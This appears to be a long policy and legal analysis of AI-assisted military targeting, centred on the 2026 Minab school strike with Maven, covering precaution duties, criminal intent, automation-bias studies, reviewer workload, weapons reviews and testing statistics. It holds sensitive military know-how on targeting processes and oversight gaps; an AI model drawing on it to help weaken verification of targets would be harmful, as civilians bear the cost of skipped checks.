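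Völkerrechtsblog explains that commanders usually have to rely on intelligence agencies for information about distant targets, but must still assess how reliable it is. It adds that officers were expected to consult the satellite-imagery agency when the Defense Intelligence Agency's data was out of date, so the United States had a procedure for this problem.

The state also cannot easily defend itself by pointing out that its knowledge was scattered. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019, the agency that kept the old label and the command that attacked all worked for the same government. An officer may be able to say that nobody passed on the analyst's note, but the failure to pass it on was the government's own.

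Under the US manual, commanders also had to presume that the building was civilian. The military label was evidence against that, but it was about a decade out of date. If commanders had also been warned that the record needed checking, as CNN's sources say, the label was a weak reason to set the presumption aside.

Iran may have breached its own duties by running a school beside a naval base. The introduction to Boothby's article raises the question of why it did so, and Amnesty International (2026) called on Iran to move civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible. Even so, one side's failure to protect its civilians does not release the other from its duties. The school's location would also matter more if blast from the base had killed the children, but the mission found that the missiles were aimed at the school itself.

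### What was feasible on the first day

A precaution is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. An infantry platoon under fire may be able to do little more than look through binoculars. The United States could do more, because it was planning an attack on a fixed building, on a date it had chosen, with satellites overhead.

The information was not hard to get. Völkerrechtsblog cites legal scholar Marko Milanovic's argument that the military could presumably have identified the school from public sources, since journalists could. The journalists had an advantage because they knew which building to examine, while analysts had thousands of records. But the December 2025 satellite image showed children in the yard, so even a brief look should have raised doubts.

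The best argument for the United States is that surprise is especially valuable on the opening day of a war, and a force that waits to verify everything may give the enemy time to move missiles and ships. But an analyst opening a photograph would not have alerted Iran, and the United States could have removed one building from the target list and still attacked the rest of the base.

A second argument comes from a review of NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, published in 2000 by the UN tribunal's prosecutor. According to the review, a few failures do not necessarily show that precautions were inadequate if those precautions worked in a very high percentage of cases. One wrong building among 1,000 targets would be an error rate of 0.1%.

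A low error rate would help the United States' case if it had a sound procedure that rarely failed, but CNN's sources describe commanders who bypassed warnings to save time. Nobody outside the military knows how many other first-day targets had old records, or how many of those turned out to be civilian, so the error rate could be well above 0.1%. Even a low rate would not excuse an officer who skipped an easy check on a particular building.

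The software may have made the check even easier. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, AI targeting platforms can flag the age of data and prompt further verification, so using the old data was preventable. That is hard to reconcile with the report that Palantir added functions for re-examining intelligence only after the strike. Even without those functions, staff could have sorted the targets by the date of their last review and rechecked the oldest first.

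### Can faster targeting make verification less feasible?

Whether a check is feasible depends partly on the time available. If targets are produced faster, there is less time to check each one unless checking speeds up too. A commander might then argue that a fuller check was not feasible.

Without limits, this argument would let an army reduce its legal duties by buying faster software. One way to limit it is to ask who created the shortage of time. A crew facing a rocket launcher about to fire has only seconds because of the enemy's actions. On 28 February, analysts were short of time largely because the United States had decided how many targets to attack and when.

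An attacker's own timetable can still have military value. Destroying 50 missile launchers at once may prevent them from firing or scattering, which may justify checking them less thoroughly than the attacker otherwise would. But it does not justify checking every other target in the plan less thoroughly. The commander needs to ask what would be lost by delaying the strike on each target.

Suppose a first-day list contains 300 launchers, ships and radars that could soon move or fire, and 700 fixed buildings. For 100 of the buildings, nobody has looked at a recent picture. Postponing those 100 would leave 900 targets for the first day. If one of them is a headquarters whose staff will leave by evening, the commander has an argument for striking it at once, if other evidence shows it is still a headquarters. If another is an old storage building, waiting a day would probably make little difference.

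US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign and, according to Völkerrechtsblog, nearly 2,000 in the first four days. They therefore averaged about 330 a day after the first day. This pace suggests that the school building could have waited for one of the slower days, unless planners had a specific reason to think it was urgent.

Better technology can also make more verification feasible. The prosecutor's review said commanders must have an effective system for gathering intelligence and must direct their forces to use the technical means available to identify targets. An army that can compare satellite images in minutes can be expected to check targets more thoroughly than one that relies on paper maps. If Maven saves hours of copying data between systems, some of that time can go into checking. No court appears to have decided how far a self-imposed timetable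 can reduce the duty to verify, but the purpose of Article 57 is a reason not to let speed alone reduce it.

### Must the attacker know that the target is civilian?

Criminal lawyers distinguish several states of mind. A commander who knows that a building is a school and attacks it anyway acts with knowledge. One who realises there is a serious risk that it is a school, and attacks without a good reason for taking that risk, is reckless. One who never thinks about the risk, but should have, is negligent. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for this kind of war crime, but almost nobody argues that negligence is.

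The ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, supports the stricter view. It criminalizes intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects, and generally requires both intent and knowledge. It has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack. On this reading, an officer who sincerely believed the school was a naval building did not commit the crime, even if the belief was careless. Boothby takes a similar position, as did General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command. In 2016 he said of the US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

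Other authorities accept recklessness as enough for a war crime. The Protocol makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In its 2003 Galić judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not mere negligence, though that case concerned the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo, not a single strike based on an old record. In March, Amnesty International said that certain failures of precaution at Minab would amount to "recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack" and must be investigated as a war crime. A Lawfare article also argues that individuals may be guilty if they were reckless enough.

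But the Protocol only partly supports the mission's case. It makes an indiscriminate attack a grave breach only if the attacker knows that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. An officer who thought the building was full of sailors would not have known that. The ICRC's study of customary law includes a broader crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that kills or injures civilians, which does not require this knowledge. The mission's wording follows the broader version, so its case depends on whether that version is binding customary law and what state of mind it requires.

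A practical argument for accepting recklessness is that if only knowledge counts, the less a commander checks, the safer he is from prosecution. Courts could deal with the worst cases by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, for example when an officer refuses to open a picture because he suspects what it will show. That would still not cover an officer who leaves the picture unopened simply to keep to the schedule.

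The argument on the other side is that commanders always know some of their intelligence is wrong. Suppose 700 targets have old records, and each has a 1% chance of having become civilian. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one has become civilian is:

1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999

The commander can be almost certain that the list contains a civilian building, though each building on it has only a 1% chance of being civilian. Treating every such attack as a crime would make large campaigns almost impossible to conduct lawfully. But recklessness also depends on whether there was a good reason to take the risk. A 1% chance of bombing a school is much harder to justify if a ten-minute check would show that the building is a school.

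### Who might have been reckless at Minab

A state's knowledge can be spread across several offices, but a court cannot convict an officer by combining what he knew with what somebody else knew. The reports describe people in very different positions:

| Person | What they reportedly or probably knew | A crime if knowledge is required? | A crime if recklessness is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | The building was a school | No, because the analyst took no part in the attack | No |
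| Staff who expected Maven to flag old data | Perhaps nothing that suggested a problem | No | Probably not, though they may have been negligent |
| Senior officers who bypassed warnings | The intelligence was years old and needed checking | Probably not, unless they knew or deliberately avoided learning that it was a school | Possibly |
| Crew that launched the missiles | Probably only the coordinates and mission data | No | Probably not |

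The dispute over recklessness therefore matters most for the senior officers. If CNN's sources are right, it could decide whether they have a case to answer.

The Lawfare article also calls for investigators to consider whether Hegseth's cuts to civilian-harm staff helped make the attack possible. Soon after the war began, he criticised "stupid rules of engagement" and said they interfered with winning, according to Michigan Public (2026). His remarks could be evidence of his attitude to restraints on force, but to show that he was criminally responsible for Minab, a prosecutor would have to connect his decisions to this strike and prove that he recognised the risk they created.

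The prosecutor's review of NATO's campaign considered a very similar mistake, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and recommended no criminal investigation. The aircrew had been given the wrong target, and the reviewers thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for wrong information that another agency had given them. If American commanders simply received a bad record from the Defense Intelligence Agency, as the first accounts of Minab suggested, the same reasoning would probably protect them.

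It would protect them much less if they had been told to have the intelligence rechecked and chose not to wait. Even then, a standard notice attached to hundreds of records would be weaker evidence of recklessness than a message saying that nobody had checked the buildings beside this base for years.

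## What human approval caught and missed across the cases

In most of these attacks, a person approved the target or had a chance to stop the weapon, but what that person could see, and for how long, varied greatly.

| Case | System | Where the error entered | What the approver could see | Time to decide | Evidence independent of the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis air defence | The crew's reports | Large screens that did not show changing altitude | Under five minutes | No, but the machine's own data was right |
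| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot air defence | The computer's classification | An apparent anti-radiation missile | About one minute | No |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot air defence | A false missile track, in Hawley's account | An apparent ballistic missile | Unclear | No |
| Barisha van, 2019 | Maven image recognition, reportedly | Perhaps people's judgement of intent | A van moving in the dark | About one minute | Yes for the van's movements, no for who was inside |
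| Libya, 2020 | Kargu-2 drone | No error established | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Lavender | Scores, definitions of membership and phone locations | A name, and the intelligence behind it if the officer looked | 20 seconds to five hours | Sometimes |
| Minab school, 2026 | Maven Smart System | An old database record | A military label and, according to CNN, warnings about old data | Months of planning | None known |
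| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Molniya drone with onboard AI | Probably the choice of a petrol station | Nothing after launch | None after launch | None after launch |

These cases are attacks that went wrong or remain in dispute, so they can't show how often approval works. When a reviewer rejects a bad target, no attack takes place for journalists to investigate.

In the few successful checks on record, officers had evidence besides the label they were checking. Captain Rogers held fire at 20 miles because his crew had detected no fighter radar, and the captain of USS Sides judged the same plane harmless partly from its course. In Gaza, some officers listened to a suspect's calls before they confirmed him as a militant.

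Lack of time doesn't explain all the misses. The Patriot crew had about a minute to judge the Tornado, but American planners had months to look at the building in Minab.

### Do people defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It can lead to errors of commission, when someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer who approves a wrong name because Lavender listed it makes an error of commission. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old data may have made an error of omission.

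People can also reject sound automated advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the Vincennes as a case in which Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner. That overstates what Aegis did, because the system left the identification to the crew.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Each participant judged ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most trials, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

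In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0%. These figures understate the problem because the AI's advice was apparently correct in about half of those trials. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rates when the AI was wrong were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human adviser as for an AI, but nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested.

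The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably misleading. It covers 516 cadet trials, and the easier trials with AI advice should total about 519 (236 × 5 × 0.44). The figure therefore seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

For targeting, a more serious limitation is that the study counts automation bias only when someone changes an answer. It misses cases where someone already holds a wrong belief and the software's output matches it, which is closer to what may have happened at Minab. It also could not measure errors of omission. In the easier trials, participants could always see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

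*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a more realistic setting, with a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

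An officer who is warier of software may still miss its mistakes. For example, an officer might approve 70% of a human analyst's proposals and 60% of the software's, yet be equally bad at spotting the wrong ones in both. Detail helps only if it gives the officer a way to test the proposal, because three facts copied from an outdated record would make a wrong target more convincing.

Research outside the military is also mixed. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations of lethal-force decisions which suggest that people sometimes give an AI tool's data no weight.

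So we can't assume that soldiers simply obey software. But these experiments don't refute the accounts from Gaza, because a survey can't easily reproduce a superior who demands more targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that organisations can also instruct staff, through their procedures, to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The fault then lies with the organisation rather than any individual's bias. If +972 Magazine's sources are right that the army approved the use of Lavender's lists without further research, the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name was following policy, and training him to resist automation bias would have changed little.

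### When the reviewer reads the same record

A careful and sceptical reviewer can still approve a civilian target if the evidence is wrong. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 40 are civilian. The software misread an image in 20 of those, and in the other 20 a database still lists a building as military years after its use changed.

A reviewer looks at each image and opens the database record. She catches 90% of the misread images because she can see the software's mistake, but only 5% of the outdated records, when some other detail happens to look odd. The army can add either a second reviewer who works the same way or a less skilled one who looks at a new photograph without relying on the record and catches 70% of all errors.

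| Checks | Misread images left | Outdated records left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| One reviewer using the record | 2 | 19 | 21 |
| Two reviewers using the record | 0.2 | 18.1 | 18.3 |
| One reviewer using the record, one using a new photograph | 0.6 | 5.7 | 6.3 |

The second skilled reviewer catches about three more errors, while the less skilled one with a new photograph catches about 15. An army that tested its reviewers only on misread images would conclude that they catch 90% of errors, though the first reviewer catches fewer than half of all errors.

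Checking a Maven proposal in another program may not give an analyst new evidence. Maven draws on the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases, Defense One (2026) reports, so an analyst who checks the agency's record may be reading the same entry that produced the proposal. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing intelligence failures, so asking only whether the software misidentified the school is too narrow.

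Software can also filter out the alternatives before a commander sees them. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this a "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the recommended one. In a triage trap, the commander sees only a single "best" target. Telling the commander to be more sceptical then does little good, because nothing on the screen suggests what to doubt, and someone would have to check what the software removed.

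### How many reviewers a day's targets would need

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures that Al-Monitor (2026) cites. techyes reports that an official told Katrina Manson the technology had raised American capacity from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and to as many as 5,000 with language models.

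If one person reviews each target and reviewers work ten hours a day without a break, the numbers needed are:

| Targets a day | 20 seconds each | 10 minutes each | 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 400 | 1 | 7 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 17 | 200 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 84 | 1,000 |

A reviewer can confirm in 20 seconds that a name is a man's or that a point on a map lies inside a known base. Ten minutes is enough to look at a recent picture and search for a school's website. Two hours would be enough to compare older images, question an analyst and estimate who is nearby. These times are rough guesses, and some targets need days of observation.

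The Army's exercises with Maven show how using fewer staff can reduce the time available for review. A 20-person targeting cell can match the output of a much larger headquarters but may not have the same capacity to check its work. If all 20 people spent a ten-hour day only on review, each of 1,000 targets would get 12 minutes of one person's time.

An army can review fixed targets before a war, so it need not review all of the first day's 1,000 targets that day. Twenty people could review 1,000 targets in ten working days, at two hours per target. Reviewers are under more pressure later in the campaign, when new targets arrive daily and some of them move.

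Even with ten minutes per target, a reviewer may not pay full attention. At that pace he sees 60 targets in a ten-hour day, and if one in 1,000 is wrong, he will see a wrong one about every 17 days. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. A more accurate targeting tool could therefore make reviewers more likely to miss its remaining mistakes, though it might still lead to fewer wrong strikes overall.

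The speed at which targets are found matters even if every target is lawful. The law of war permits attacks on military objectives but does not require them, and armies have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the means to strike them all. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that decision-support systems erode this restraint. To illustrate, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with a system that finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. A reviewer who checks only whether each strike is lawful would approve them all.

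One possible remedy is to presume a software-assisted strike unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and the rule might encourage defenders to hide among civilians. It is also unclear whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

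### Using software to find mistakes

The strongest argument for AI in targeting is that people already make these mistakes, and software could find some of them. It can compare thousands of records with recent images, maps and school listings, and mark the records that don't match. It can run the comparison every night to keep a no-strike list current, work that the Pentagon stopped doing after staff cuts. Because software can do this without fatigue, people can save their attention for the doubtful cases.

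Suppose a target list contains 1,000 fixed sites, ten of which have become civilian, and analysts have 40 hours to check it. At ten minutes a site, they can check 240. If they choose at random, they will find two or three of the ten on average, assuming they recognise a civilian building whenever they look at one. Now suppose software flags eight of the ten, along with 10% of the military sites. The analysts can check those 107 sites in about 18 hours, and they will find all eight civilian sites among them.

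Mistakes by this kind of software also tend to do less harm than mistakes by software that proposes targets. A false alarm wastes ten minutes or delays a lawful strike. A missed school leaves the army no worse off, provided it still makes the checks it would have made without the software. The software can therefore prevent errors when it helps the army decide where to use scarce checks. But it can cause them if the army used to check all 1,000 sites and now checks only the flagged ones, because the two unflagged civilian buildings will stay on the list.

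US Central Command is now trying something like this. According to *Targeting Overhaul*, a September 2026 news summary in The Yeshiva World that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, the command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven after Minab to make dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more public information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

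These changes address several of the reported failures. Public information is especially useful because it can contradict the military's databases, as the Minab school's website did. The procedural changes may matter as much as the software, because a flag has no effect unless someone is required to act on it.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases itself. Suppose it detects a playground and an analyst takes the building off that day's list. Unless someone also corrects the Defense Intelligence Agency's record, the building could return on a later list or in another program that uses the same data. An analyst's 2019 warning about the Minab school was lost in a similar gap between systems.

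There is no public evidence that the changes work. The published account gives no error rate, no count of flagged records and no example of a strike that the new checks prevented. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old or incorrect intelligence could cause another deadly mistake. Anyone judging the checks would need to know at least how many outdated records they catch, how many good ones they flag by mistake, and how often commanders go ahead despite a flag.

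It is also unclear how much the people who made the changes knew about the original failure. In July, Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with service members involved in the strike, and that only a handful of officers could see them. US forces were still striking Iran at the time. The command may have shared the lessons more widely since.

There is little evidence so far that AI has made targeting more lawful. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm, though looser strike rules make that comparison inconclusive. Checks like those added after Minab could work better because they are meant to find reasons not to strike.

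### What the person who decides must know and do

Armed forces and manufacturers widely accept that a person should make the final decision. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, a legal magazine, a founding principle of the IDF's operations is that only a military commander can decide to use force. Admiral Cooper has given a similar assurance for US forces. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to an operator.

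Those assurances cover very different acts. A drone pilot with a clear video feed can see a bus pull up and turn the drone away, while an officer who approves a name and an address may see neither the person nor the house. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, argues that a person who is technically present is not necessarily in control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough.

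An officer who clicks "approve" without looking has made the decision but has not met the legal duty to verify the target. The commander does not have to inspect every photograph personally if a reliable process has done so and reports any doubts along with the conclusions.

Few public rules specify what such a process must include. The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to act on a target recommendation from a partner's model that the commander neither built nor reviewed and can't fully audit. Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 sets out principles for using AI, but The Cove says the policy does not yet define an operational standard.

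A useful standard for a fixed building could be simple. The approver would see where the proposal came from, when someone last confirmed the building's use, and what evidence suggested it was not military. Before approval, an analyst who had not seen the military label would describe a recent picture of the site. That would reduce the risk, which Albergotti raised about Minab, of someone seeing a base because they expect one. The analyst would also need the authority to delay approval until someone had resolved any doubt.

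A Patriot crew with one minute to decide could not follow that standard. The crew would need independent evidence before the alarm, such as a picture of the surrounding air traffic and the unencrypted transponder code that the battery had not loaded in 2003.

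## Legal review and testing before use

An army can check a targeting system for faults before anyone has to approve a strike with it. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, any party that develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine in a weapons review whether international law would forbid using it in some or all circumstances. The United States, though not a party, reviews its weapons under its own policy.

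### What a weapons review examines

A reviewing lawyer first checks whether the weapon is specifically banned, as chemical weapons and blinding lasers are. The lawyer then asks whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, whether troops can aim it at a specific military objective, and whether they can limit its effects as the law requires. These questions concern the weapon's intended use rather than any particular attack, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could murder a civilian with it.

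Firing tests answer most of a reviewer's questions about a rifle. A drone that selects its own targets is harder to review, because whether troops can aim it at military objectives depends on how well its software distinguishes a tank from a tractor in different weather. The lawyer needs a false-positive rate measured in conditions like those the troops will face, so the review can be no more reliable than the testing. The treaty doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and outsiders rarely learn what a reviewer asked.

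### Does targeting software count?

Lavender produces ratings and Maven produces recommendations, but neither releases a bomb. A military could therefore treat both as intelligence software and never submit them for weapons review. Whether the law allows this depends on what "means or method of warfare" covers.

A method of warfare is usually understood as a way of fighting. That arguably includes scoring a population, listing the people above a threshold and bombing them at home. A reviewer who examined only the bombs would not have learned how 37,000 people came to be on Lavender's list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* makes a related argument about American policy. It says the decision to strike increasingly lies in the software that combines data, picks targets and directs the drones, so the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover that software as well as the drone.

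CSIS would extend the definition to any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A strict reading would still exclude Lavender and Maven, because an officer approves each target. But CSIS also says the rules should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which might include a translation program. It does not want to slow the technology down, and it urges the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now because Russia already is.

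Operators and commanders are responsible for using software lawfully, but that does not exempt the software from review, since armies also review rifles, which bear no responsibility either. The case against review is that software harms nobody until a person acts on it, and Article 57 already governs what that person does. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

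A more practical objection is that maps, satellites and databases also influence targeting, and if each needed a weapons review, lawyers would have little time for the tools that matter most. A reviewer also can't judge decision-support software from its design alone. Some Israeli units reportedly treated a Lavender listing as a lead to investigate, while others treated it as sufficient proof. A favourable review of the software could therefore have reassured people about a practice the reviewer never saw.

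These objections justify narrowing the review, but not dropping it. An army could review any software that proposes or ranks particular people or objects for attack, or that estimates civilian harm, together with the procedure for using it. For Lavender, that would have meant examining the threshold, the corroboration officers needed and the time they had. Shoker and Dorsey similarly argue in *Testing the Limits* that evaluators should examine the model together with its data and screens, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work.

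### The American rules and their status in late 2026

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It requires that the people who command or operate these weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The phrase has never been clearly defined, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes.

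War on the Rocks explains that the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires some autonomous weapons to pass two senior reviews on top of the usual checks. One comes before the weapon enters the acquisition process and the other before troops use it. The directive exempts weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, as well as human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. Patriot and Aegis would probably qualify for the second exemption, although crews using them have shot down an airliner and two friendly jets.

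The directive's text supports War on the Rocks' claim that it does not require a human "in the loop", since the purpose of the senior review is to decide whether to allow weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Even so, officials often describe the directive as guaranteeing a human in the loop, as the official who spoke to NOTUS did.

It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. Breaking Defense reported that as of 2019 no weapon had needed to go through it, and that the department can waive it for urgent military need. The 2023 rewrite of the directive added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but no major new limits. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

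The policy has been unsettled since January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on speeding up AI adoption. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the memo "apparently removed" the human-judgement requirement. But the directive seems to have stayed in force. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

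The deadline for the update was 3 September. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that week that the deadline was near, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update. The January 2023 text may therefore no longer be current.

Congress may also write some of the rules into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the existing review a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The final law may differ from the committee's text.

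### Battlefields unlike the test range

Recognition software tends to do worse on scenes unlike its training footage, as Maven's first models did in unfamiliar terrain. Trump's memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. Troops in a war need both, but a test on familiar footage measures only reliability.

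Even reliability takes a lot of testing to establish. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can look for the failure rate at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. The last column below multiplies each rate by 13,000, the number of targets the United States reported striking in the first 38 days of the Iran war.

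| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 13,000 targets at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,300 |
| 300 | 1% | 130 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so testers need about 4,700 trials in total with no second failure. Air defence needs far more trials. Showing that Patriot would misclassify fewer than one friendly aircraft in a million would take three million clean trials. Only a simulation could provide that many, and it would cover only the situations its designers thought to include.

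The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, 2,970 in clear weather and 30 in smoke. Together, the trials seem to rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, but the smoke trials alone can't rule out a rate of almost 10% in smoke. An enemy has good reason to create the conditions in which the software does worst. If the enemy lights fires and half of all attacks take place in smoke, nearly one attack in 20 could fail without contradicting the test results.

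Independence between trials is just as easily lost. Three thousand video frames of 30 trucks are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, because software that misreads a truck in one frame will probably misread it in the next. Testers also have to recognise failures. Lavender's testers may not have done so if they shared its developers' loose definition of a Hamas operative.

The usual remedy is to test in realistic conditions against people who are trying to defeat the system. The Senate draft would require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". An opposing team could hide vehicles, jam links and send civilian traffic down the road without warning the operators. Testers should report the results for each condition separately, and commanders should use the weapon only in conditions where it has passed.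 In the example above, they would not use it in smoke until tests had shown that it worked there.

Such testing needs money and staff. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds. In his memorandum, Trump asks for an AI test range as part of a computing plan, but only if Congress provides the funds.

Tests also need to include the people who will use the system. Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey say that companies mostly evaluate language models in controlled, static settings. Those tests show little about how a tired officer uses a model's answers under time pressure.

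A test can involve users and still measure the wrong thing, as one Army exercise shows. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Defense Department told Congress that an AI assistant had cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% during the exercise. No one independent has verified the figure, and it measures only speed. To find out whether the assistant protects civilians, the Army could place a known number of schools and clinics in an exercise and count how many the staff miss with and without it.

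### Updates after approval

A review covers the system as it was on the day of the review. Developers then retrain the model, fix faults and add data sources, and each change can affect results that were correct before.

Freezing the software would avoid this problem, but leaving a fault unfixed can get people killed, as happened at Dhahran, where the Patriot battery was still running without its timing fix. Developers retrained Maven's models for Ukraine in one night, too quickly for anyone to repeat a full set of trials. A system that changed every week and needed 3,000 new trials each time would require 156,000 trials a year.

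Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when changes make an approved weapon substantially different. This spares officials from reviewing every minor fix, but someone has to decide which changes are substantial, and the amount of new code is a poor guide. Lowering Lavender's threshold required no new code, yet it could have added thousands of names. A sensible rule would therefore also cover changes to thresholds, target definitions and where troops may use the system.

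Shoker and Dorsey want oversight throughout a system's life, from design onwards. Some of that work can take fairly little effort. After an update, developers could run the old and new versions on the same 100,000 stored images and have analysts inspect only the images on which the versions disagree. If there are 400 of those, the analysts could check them in a day or two and see whether the update fixed more errors than it introduced. They would still miss any error that both versions make, so this comparison can't replace fresh trials.

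Language models add a further difficulty because their makers can change them, and an unannounced update could make test results worthless. Trump's memorandum should help testers, since it bars companies from making material changes to a system that forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. But it also tells agencies to bring in the newest models from several suppliers "without delay", which leaves less time to test each one.

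### Proportionality has no answer key

Testers can score aircraft recognition because someone knows which aircraft it was, but a judgment about proportionality may have no agreed answer. If an officer expects to kill six civilians while destroying a rocket workshop, six out of ten experienced military lawyers might approve the strike and four might refuse. A software recommendation to strike would match the majority view, but testers couldn't mark it correct. If developers trained the software on an army's past decisions, it would learn that army's habits, such as accepting 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter.

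One way to address this problem is to test the facts on which the judgement relies. For example, an estimate of how many people are in a building can be checked against the true number, even if investigators learn that number only later. The Israeli formula for estimating who remained in a neighbourhood would have failed such a test at the Malaka family's house.

Testers can also check for consistency. Software that approves a strike expected to kill 60 civilians but rejects the same strike when it is expected to kill six has made a mistake, whatever the right limit is. Its answer also shouldn't change if testers change only the region where the strike takes place. Passing these tests would not show that the software's judgements are lawful, so a commander would still have to do the final weighing.

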